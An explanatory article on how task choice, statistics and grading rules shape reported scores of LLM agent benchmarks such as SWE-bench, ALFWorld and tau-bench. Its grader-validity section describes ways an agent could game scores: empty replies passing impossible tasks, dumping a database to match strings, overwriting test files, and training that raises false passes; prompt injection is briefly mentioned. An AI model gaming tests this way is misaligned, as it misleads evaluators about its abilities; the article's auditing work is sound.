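# How benchmark tasks, scoring and test conditions shape the reported robustness of LLM agents

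## What is an agent benchmark, and what is a robust score?

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring how often a software agent built on a large language model (LLM) reaches a given goal. The model only reads and writes text, so it needs a surrounding program to act. This program, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), supplies the prompt, passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and ends the run at a set limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and harness together. The harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores on one set of coding tasks that range from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

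### The parts of a benchmark

A task is a goal with a starting state and a success criterion. The agent pursues the goal in an environment, which is the software it acts in, such as a code repository, a website or a text game. The protocol specifies how the agent and the environment communicate, including file layout, tool names, message format and the number of steps allowed. One attempt at a task is a run, and the full record of its commands and responses is a trajectory.

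A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. It may be a set of tests, a rule, a person or another model, and it usually inspects the state the run left behind. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the final state matters more for agents than for question-answering models because agent tasks usually have no single correct answer to compare against (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024, *AI Agents That Matter*).

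The last component is the summary metric, which combines many verdicts into one number. Most papers report pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Two alternatives are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The three can differ widely for the same agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model run in the harness used to train it.

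### Two examples: SWE-bench and ALFWorld

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real software. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only those that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

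The agent receives the issue text and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which average 195 words and 438,000 lines respectively. It must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The original human fix, or gold patch, edits about 33 lines on average. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

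The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Most papers now use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks released by OpenAI and the benchmark's creators. Human reviewers first screened out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. According to Anthropic, scores on this subset rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

ALFWorld is a set of household chores in the form of text games. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it from a visual household simulator with 120 rooms. It has six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, or finding two objects of one kind. The agent reads a short description of what is in front of it and types commands to go to a cabinet, open it, take a bowl and clean it. A command that fails produces the reply "Nothing happens".

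The benchmark has 3,553 training games and two test splits. The 140 "seen" games repeat combinations of task, object and room from the training set, but change the objects' locations and quantities. The 134 "unseen" games take place in rooms that do not occur in training. The creators' agent solved 40% of the seen and 37% of the unseen games in text form. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that trained language agents now complete about 90%, and shows that a simple script can solve every unseen game.

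Papers that report "ALFWorld success" do not all use the same protocol. The agents that Chen and Chen examined have 50 steps and get a list of the currently permitted commands at each one. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ALFWorld without such a list and with a limit of 20 turns in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* The games are the same, but scores from the two setups are not directly comparable.

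### What the score estimates

The quantity behind a success rate is an average taken twice, over tasks and over the agent's own randomness:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim A(u)}\,[\,r(t,u)\,]$$

Here $u$ is a task, and $D$ is the probability distribution over all the tasks the benchmark could have contained. $A(u)$ is the agent working on $u$ under the benchmark's protocol, and $t$ is one run, which can turn out differently each time. The grader's score $r(t,u)$ is 1 for success, 0 for failure, or something in between if the benchmark gives partial credit. $\mathbb{E}$ is the long-run average. If $D$ held just two equally likely tasks, and the agent succeeded on one in 90% of runs and on the other in 50%, $S$ would be 0.7.

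Nobody can observe $S$ directly. A benchmark has a closed test set of $n$ tasks, and an evaluator runs the agent $k$ times on each, averages within each task and then averages over tasks. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) uses this procedure under the name avg@k. The result is an estimate of $S$, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how far off it may be by treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The variance of the estimate has two sources:

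$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{k}\right)$$

The first term, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, arises because some tasks are harder for the agent than others, so another sample of tasks would have given another score. The second comes from randomness between runs, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs on one task. Repeating runs shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest requires more tasks.

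If an agent solves half of 500 tasks in one run each, the standard error of its score is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either way. For an agent that solves 90% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, the interval extends about 5 points either way. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. When tasks come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger. Miller found that it was more than three times as large on one reading-comprehension test. SWE-bench may well have this problem, since 850 of its 2,294 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

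An agent's score can vary substantially between runs even when the tasks stay fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two levels of sampling randomness, repeating each configuration ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and a gap remained even when sampling randomness was set to zero. An improvement of two or three points between two single runs can therefore be due to chance alone.

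This arithmetic applies only to $D$. For SWE-bench, $D$ is something like "accepted fixes, with tests, to popular Python projects". A larger sample would estimate the score on such fixes more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the agent does on a private codebase in another language, or on work that nobody has written tests for. The assumption of random sampling is convenient but false even within $D$. The benchmark's creators chose the projects for their popularity and good upkeep, and developers who tune version after version of their agents against the same closed test set get scores that overstate $S$.

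### Four changes under which a score might hold

NIST, the US standards institute, treats robustness and generalizability as one property and adopts an international definition of it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition does not specify the circumstances. For agents, at least four kinds of change fit it, and they alter different parts of the formula.

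*New tasks from the same source.* The evaluator draws new tasks from an unchanged $D$. For SWE-bench, these would be later issues from the same 12 projects, and Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection process so that it could keep producing them. ALFWorld's unseen split also belongs here. Shridhar and colleagues describe it as a test of out-of-distribution generalization, which is accurate for the rooms. But the simulator, commands and six task types are the same as in the training games, so success in unfamiliar rooms isn't evidence that an agent can do unfamiliar kinds of work.

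*New environments* replace $D$ with a different distribution, in which the observations, actions and background knowledge are different. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one of five environments (a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, ALFWorld and a grid world) and tested them in the other four. They define all of ALFWorld, including unseen rooms, as a single environment.

Some tests keep the goal $u$ fixed and change the conditions under which the agent runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses three such perturbations: tool failures such as timeouts, harmless changes to the environment such as reordered data fields or renamed parameters, and rewordings of the instruction. Changing the harness is a borderline case because, by the usual definition, it creates a new agent, but it is still a useful test of the underlying model. *Multi-Harness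 Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* keeps the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and their hidden tests constant, and compares results from four harnesses used in training with results from a fifth that was not.

*Changes chosen by an adversary.* Someone who wants the agent to fail picks the change, perhaps after studying how the agent works. A common method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. An average over possible changes is then the wrong summary, since the attacker needs only one that works. The relevant quantity is the lowest score over everything the attacker could do:

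$$S_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c \in C} S_c$$

where $C$ is the set of changes open to the attacker and $S_c$ the score under change $c$. Any real test tries only part of $C$. AgentDojo, for example, has 629 prompt-injection cases by the count of Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*. The lowest score on a fixed list of attacks is at best an upper limit on $S_{\text{worst}}$, because an attack missing from the list may do more damage. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their robustness measure and restrict it to natural variation and accidental faults.

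### Gain and retained gain

Much of the research on agents reports that scores rise after developers train the model further or rewrite the harness. The gain is the changed agent's score minus its starting version's score on the same test. The retained gain is the part of that gain that remains when the test changes.

In a hypothetical example, an agent scores 20% on the old test before training and 60% after, a gain of 40 points. On a new test, it scores 20% before training and 30% after, a gain of 10 points. The agent has therefore retained a quarter of its gain on the new test.

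This differs from the robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues, who divide an agent's score under changed conditions by its score under normal ones and cap the result at 1. By that method, the trained agent in the example gets 30/60, or 0.5, while the untrained one gets 20/20, or 1, even though the trained agent is better on both tests. The ratio reasonably measures how much an agent loses when conditions change, but we need to compare the trained agent with the untrained one to tell whether the training helped elsewhere. Xi and colleagues make this comparison. They report the average gain over the untrained model separately for held-in environments, which the agent trained in, and held-out ones.

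Retained gain can be imprecise because it is a ratio of two differences, each with sampling error. If the new test in the example had 100 tasks with one run each, the 10-point gain would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 22 points, and the retained share could be anywhere from zero to more than half. Miller recommends comparing two agents task by task, which usually narrows the interval. Retained gain also means little when the original gain is small, or when the starting version already scores close to 100% on the new test and has no room to improve.

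### A precedent from game-playing agents

Researchers were comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks before LLM agents existed. The standard test for game-playing programs was a collection of Atari games. An agent trained and was tested on the same game, where it kept meeting nearly identical situations, so a high score could come from skill or from something close to memorised moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen to distinguish the two. Procgen consists of 16 simple video games. A program generates a practically unlimited number of random levels for each game, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on others.

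The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. With small sets, the agents overfitted heavily in almost every game, doing far better on the levels they had practised than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In a second experiment, the agents always played the training levels in the same fixed order, much as in an Atari game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

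Procgen tested small neural networks that learned each game from scratch, using 64-by-64-pixel images. An LLM agent starts with broad knowledge from its training text, so the 10,000-level figure does not apply to it. The experimental design still applies, but LLM benchmarks were slow to adopt it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets and some had none.

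## How does the choice of tasks set the score?

Procgen can generate unlimited new levels, but developers of LLM agent benchmarks usually have to find or write their tasks, check that a program can grade them, and decide how much each one counts. Those decisions determine the distribution $D$ that the score is based on. Different but equally careful decisions can move an agent's score by tens of points or change its rank.

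### From raw material to a task list

Many coding benchmarks follow SWE-bench and take their tasks from merged pull requests. Others use tasks written by their developers, such as the 555 in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which are based on customer-support, sales and similar business workflows. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to discard tasks in which a language model would save less than 10% of the worker's time. Such a filter probably raises the average score, because it removes tasks where models are of little help.

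*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that turns GitHub history into coding tasks in 20 programming languages. It gives a complete count of what each filter in the pipeline removes.

| Filter | Pull requests left | Share kept | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | | |
| Changes or adds tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | Up: drops work that nobody tests automatically |
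| Resolves a written issue | 805,598 | 9% | Up: drops work that nobody described beforehand |
| Project has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 72% | Probably up: models know popular projects better |
| Project installs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 | 7% | Up: drops software that is hard to set up |
| Issue text is clear | 33,049 | 80% | Up: drops vague requests |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | Slightly up: drops unreliable tests |

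The last column is inferred, because nobody scored agents on the discarded pull requests. About one pull request in 920 became a task. The installation step removed 93% of the candidates that reached it, partly because the agent that set up each project succeeded on only about a fifth of the repositories. Each project also had to run in a single container, which excluded systems that depend on several services or an outside database.

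Some filters probably lower scores. For example, *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a similar pipeline, accepts only codebases of more than 10,000 lines. When Jimenez and colleagues tested Claude 2 in 2023, its success rate fell considerably as its input got longer.

The requirement that a program can grade the result also affects the score indirectly. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real tasks in the same field because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. METR did not know how large the gap was.

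The manual screening behind SWE-bench Verified, the last of the four construction steps outlined in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), makes the score fairer and probably higher. SWE-bench Lite gives some idea of how choosing easier tasks changes results. Jimenez and colleagues picked 300 of their 2,294 tasks, favoring more self-contained ones and focusing on functional bug fixes. Claude 2 resolved 1.97% of the full set and 3.00% of Lite. The difference is only a few tasks, but all six models they compared did better on Lite.

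### Filtering by difficulty

Developers also select tasks for difficulty, because a benchmark that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) acknowledges that it mostly writes tasks that current models fail but might solve in one or two years, and that this may introduce selection bias.

The bias is most severe when developers discard whatever one particular model can solve. In one of the 2023 SWE-bench tests, each model received the files that needed editing. Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks, and SWE-Llama 13b, a model trained by the benchmark's creators, resolved 91. Claude 2 resolved only 42% of those 91. If a developer had built a "hard" benchmark from the 2,184 tasks that Claude 2 failed, and both models repeated their results, SWE-Llama would resolve about 53 tasks (2.4%) and Claude 2 none. SWE-Llama would then rank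 first, even though it resolved fewer tasks on the full benchmark. In practice Claude 2 would resolve some tasks by luck on a second attempt, but the filter would still remove all of its original successes and only some of SWE-Llama's.

Moving to a harder set of tasks also lowers scores. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Pro, although leading scores on Verified had already passed 80%.

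### Weights and a reversed ranking

A benchmark's overall score also depends on how its tasks are averaged. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) tested four models on 2,057 tasks in 13 families. Two of the families test whether agents ground their answers in sources. In one, the agent must find the right web page for a question that contains no link. In the other, it must ignore a pasted link whose address imitates a real site. The open model gpt-oss-120b came first on both (0.78 and 0.89), but last on SQL database queries (0.24), recovery from tool errors (0.25) and planning with several tools (0.44).

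A benchmark with only the grounding families would rank the models very differently from one with only the other three:

| Model | Mean of the 2 grounding families | Mean of SQL, error recovery and multi-tool planning | All 13 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 63.5% | 85.7% | 88% |
| gemma-4-31B | 65.5% | 78.3% | 86% |
| gemma4:26b | 49.5% | 79.3% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.5% | 31.0% | 71% |

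The first two columns can be combined with a weight $w$ on grounding and $1-w$ on the other three families. Then gpt-oss-120b beats Qwen3.7-Max when

$$0.835w + 0.310(1-w) > 0.635w + 0.857(1-w),$$

which works out to $w$ above about 0.73. With equal weight on each of the five families, $w$ is 0.4 and Qwen leads by 77% to 52%. The test results do not determine the right value of $w$. A company that wants an agent to look up sources might reasonably set it high, and one that wants an agent for its sales database would set it near zero.

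Small samples don't explain the reversal. On the family without links, gpt-oss-120b leads the next model by 25 points, with a 95% margin of about 10 points on that difference. Its 7-point lead on imitation links is less certain because the margin is about 8 points.

Toruk's choice of task families matters much more here than how they are weighted in the average. The 13 families have between 150 and 196 tasks each, and weighting the paper's seven broader categories equally does not change the ranking of the four models.

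Family size is a bigger issue in METR's suite of 228 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, where families range from one task to 20. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that weighting tasks equally estimates success on a randomly drawn task, while weighting families equally estimates success in a randomly drawn family. METR's square-root weighting is a compromise between the two.

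### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen list is a limited sample. If an agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, with one run each, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points and the margin about 3.5. An agent that completes 123 of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games scores 91.8%, with a margin of about 4.6 points. Near 100%, a symmetrical margin is slightly misleading, because there is more room for error below the score than above it. The Wilson interval, which Toruk uses, allows for this and runs from 85.9% to 95.4% in the ALFWorld example.

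Many agent benchmarks are small. Four of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, have 50 tasks or fewer. The smallest has 33, so a score of 50% on it has a margin of error of 17 points. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula also assumes independent tasks, which tasks from one repository are not. They share a codebase, a test framework and often a set of unusual conventions, so an agent that misunderstands the project may fail many of them together. Extra tasks from that project then add less information than their number suggests. For groups of equal size $m$, the variance grows by a factor of

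$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose 500 tasks come equally from 12 repositories, about 42 each, and $\rho$ is only 0.05. The variance triples, and the margin on a score of 80% grows from 3.5 to about 6.1 points. The 500 tasks are then worth about 165 independent ones. This wider interval is the relevant one for anybody who wants to know how an agent does on other projects. For new issues in the same 12 projects, the repositories are fixed and the narrower interval is closer to the truth.

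To account for such groups, METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and recording how much the result varies. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

METR's data also show that repeated runs often add little new information, because agents mostly either can or can't do a given task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, an agent's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%.

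### How many tasks does a comparison need?

Many users of a benchmark only need to know which of two agents is better. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examines how early an evaluator could have stopped and still reached the same conclusion as with the full benchmark. It uses public task-by-task results from SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified, AppWorld (where agents operate everyday apps through code) and tau-bench (customer-service conversations).

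For each pair of agents, Huang's method replays the recorded results in random order and stops after a set fraction of tasks. It then resamples those results to test whether one agent's lead is secure. It declares a verdict only if at most 5% of the resamples reverse the lead and every group of tasks, such as those from one repository, has appeared roughly in proportion to its size. Otherwise, it leaves the comparison unresolved. Huang repeated this with 500 random orders per comparison, or 2,000 for tau-bench.

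A fraction counted as sufficient if wrong verdicts in either direction made up at most 5% of the relevant cases, verdicts reached without the required groups at most 5%, and unresolved comparisons at most 25%. The table lists the smallest sufficient fraction for each of three questions: whether one agent leads at all, by more than 5 points, or by more than 10 points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Over 5 points | Over 10 points |
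|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong verdicts rare, but it left 56% of comparisons unresolved. Close scores explain part of this, since a much smaller fraction of the tasks was needed when a lead had to exceed 5 or 10 points.

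The rule about groups is a more likely reason than close scores for SWE-bench Verified needing 90% of its tasks. Close scores can't explain the 90%, because 54 of the 78 pairs differ by more than 10 points, about the same proportion as on AppWorld, where 15% of the tasks were enough. But a small repository may not appear until late in a random order, and Huang found that moving from 75% to 90% of tasks improved repository coverage and brought unresolved comparisons under the limit. On Lite, relaxing the rule by one task per repository lowered the requirement for "any lead" from over 95% to 75%.

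Huang also tried running the cheapest tau-bench tasks first. Running a quarter of the tasks this way cost only 11.5% as much as the full benchmark, but the sample always missed required domains. In four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark, the partial run failed to show a lead that large.

The replay treats the full benchmark's result as correct. If one agent beats another by a single task out of 300, a partial run has to reproduce that result, even though a new set of 300 tasks might well reverse it. The fractions therefore measure agreement with results on the existing tasks, and any claim about future tasks must also account for sampling error.

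### Rankings across domains

A ranking can be precise on one benchmark and still fail to carry over to another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between models. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. For rankings across several benchmarks, their measure of reliability has this form:

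$$R = \frac{V}{V + H/a + B/b + T/N}$$

$V$ is the variance from differences in models' general ability. $H$ is the variance from how well models suit particular harnesses, and $B$ is the same for benchmarks. $T$ combines the variance from how well models suit particular tasks with random variation. The evaluator uses $a$ harnesses, $b$ benchmarks and $N$ tasks in total. A value of 1 means the observed ranking reflects only general ability.

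Adding tasks shrinks only the last term. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise a single benchmark's reliability for ranking models by at most 0.097, because each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had results from only two or three harnesses. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks shrinks $B/b$ without changing $N$. Hardy and colleagues project that replacing one benchmark with nine, while keeping the total number of tasks the same, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The projection comes from a fitted statistical model and assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative.

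Rankings also vary among parts of a single benchmark. Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 agents in nine business domains, and the top eight finished within 2.88 points. Muse Glimmer 30B was 12th overall with 78.7% but first in customer support, the largest and hardest domain, where it passed 85 of 125 tasks (68%). Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overall leader, was first only in retail. Some of this variation is noise. Muse's customer support score has a margin of about 8 points, and the sales domain has only 18 tasks, so a single task moves a score there by 5.6 points. Agents with similar scores also traded places when the whole test was repeated, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between rounds. There is stronger evidence that customer support is difficult, because all 16 agents scored lower there than overall. A benchmark with a larger share of such tasks would give every agent a lower score.

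Scores also vary by programming language. Badertdinov and colleagues gave seven models 60 tasks in each of five languages. Six of the seven did worse in Go than in Python, so a Python-only benchmark such as SWE-bench would overstate their ability in Go. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of the tasks in Python and 15.0% in Go, a drop too large to attribute to chance. It led in every language but Go, where GLM 4.7 was ahead by 2.2 points, but with only 60 tasks that lead may be due to chance.

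### Do trends depend on the tasks?

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of progress in AI agents. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

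In January 2026, METR revised the task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from about 16 times GPT-4's to about 59 times. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR also changed its test software, but attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new doubling time is within the old margin of error, and horizons grew exponentially with both suites.

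Individual estimates can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the first suite, counted only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing. In its March 2026 note, METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7. Almost the whole drop came from leaving out a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which that model was unusually strong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

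The same proportional increase in time horizon may reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Differences between domains are larger still. METR's 2025 comparison applied the same method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when operating a computer through its visual interface. The computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These horizon lengths are now out of date, and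 several were rough estimates from overall scores, but a 40- to 100-fold gap is hard to explain by measurement error.

In some kinds of work, task length hardly predicts success. Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers rate the answers of 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and 60% of the answers were usable without edits. The share ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study included only tasks with a substantial written part. A tenfold increase in task length lowered success by about 6.6 points, from 60% to roughly 53%. On METR's original suite, $\beta$ averaged about 0.6, and at that value the same increase would lower an agent's success from 60% to about 17%. The comparison is loose, because the workers judged written answers while METR ran agents and scored them automatically. In about half of the job families, Mertens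 and colleagues found no statistically significant link between length and success, so a time horizon means little there.

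## How do scoring rules decide what counts as success?

On a fixed list of tasks, an agent's score still depends on the rule used to pass or fail each run. The rule may fail good work or pass bad work. Even when every pass or fail is correct, an evaluator can combine the results in several ways, which can favor different agents.

### Two conditions for a valid score

A score reflects a skill only if the benchmark has both task validity and outcome validity, as defined in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has completed the task.

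The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues turns these conditions into practical checks. Developers should, for example, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and verify the quality of the tests. A grader that inspects the final state should accept every valid end state and check for unwanted changes elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

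The airline section of the customer-service benchmark tau-bench clearly fails on task validity. In 38% of its tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the rules and refuses. The grader treats an unchanged database as success, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On a few other tasks, the grader searches the reply for a string from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

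KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors. Its grader ran the agent's code and a reference program on random inputs and compared the outputs. It varied only the numbers in the inputs, not the shapes of the arrays or their layout in memory, so code that breaks on other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of these programs and found that the reported share of correct ones was about 31 percentage points too high.

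| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for a do-nothing agent |
| KernelBench | Random inputs miss array shapes and memory layouts | 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, one type of database attack | Grader looks for a command in a log, whether or not it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | Grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and its model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
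| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
| SWE-Lancer | Agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving anything |

The tau-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores an agent could get, though perhaps no serious agent has got them that way. The KernelBench and OSWorld errors did affect results from real agents. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on several benchmarks without solving the tasks.

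Audits of this kind used to require a lot of expert work. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks individual tasks for missing specifications and weak grading, and ran it on 168 benchmarks.

### What grading errors do to a gain

Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the agent really completes the task, $a$ the share of those runs that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes by mistake. The expected score is then

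$$S = aq + b(1-q)$$

Suppose a grader passes a fraction $a = 0.9$ of successful runs and $b = 0.2$ of failed runs. If training raises the true success rate $q$ from 40% to 60%, the score rises from 48% to 62%. The measured gain is 14 points instead of 20 because, when the grader's error rates stay constant, every gain is multiplied by $a-b$, which is 0.7 here.

Training can also change the error rates. If $q$ stays at 40% but the agent learns to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts, doubling $b$ to 0.4, the score rises from 48% to 60%. This 12-point gain looks much like the 14-point one, but it would vanish under a better grader.

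A change in $a$ has a similar effect. A real case comes from SkillsBench, which compares agents with and without "skills", files of written guidance for a kind of work. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) identifies three tasks whose graders enforced requirements that appeared in the skill but not in the task prompt. One is an earthquake calculation that allows a distance error of only 10 meters. The auditors tried three methods, and only one, a particular map projection, passed every test. Agents averaged 3.8% on this task without the skill and 71.2% with it.

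The three tasks made up 4% of the comparisons but accounted for 17% of the total gain, and removing them lowered the average gain across the benchmark from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The skills also contained ordinary help, so the hidden requirements don't explain all of the improvement on these tasks.

Some graders have programming errors. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of a reinforcement learning method, reports four defects in its own scorer. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the scorer defined the function that checks the answer but never called it. For another set, it stored the tests as text and never ran them. These defects could only create false passes, so they inflated the measured accuracy.

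According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the graders in MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, use the agent's own claim to decide whether it has changed a record, without examining the record itself.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) proposes eight automatic checks for faulty graders. For example, the grader must not alter the state it inspects, must give the same verdict when called twice in a row, and must not be affected by the order in which runs are scored. Other checks use runs whose correct verdict is already known, such as one that does nothing and one that states the required results without making the required changes. The do-nothing run would have exposed the problem in tau-bench immediately.

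### Tests that reject correct solutions

Coding benchmarks can score an agent's code by running it against tests. In SWE-bench and its successors, developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fixes and had no reason to allow for others.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

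The task pylint-4551, for example, has an overly strict test. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that fixes the diagrams without adding a function of that name fails because the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

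In another task, sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three issues with one mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI observed that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

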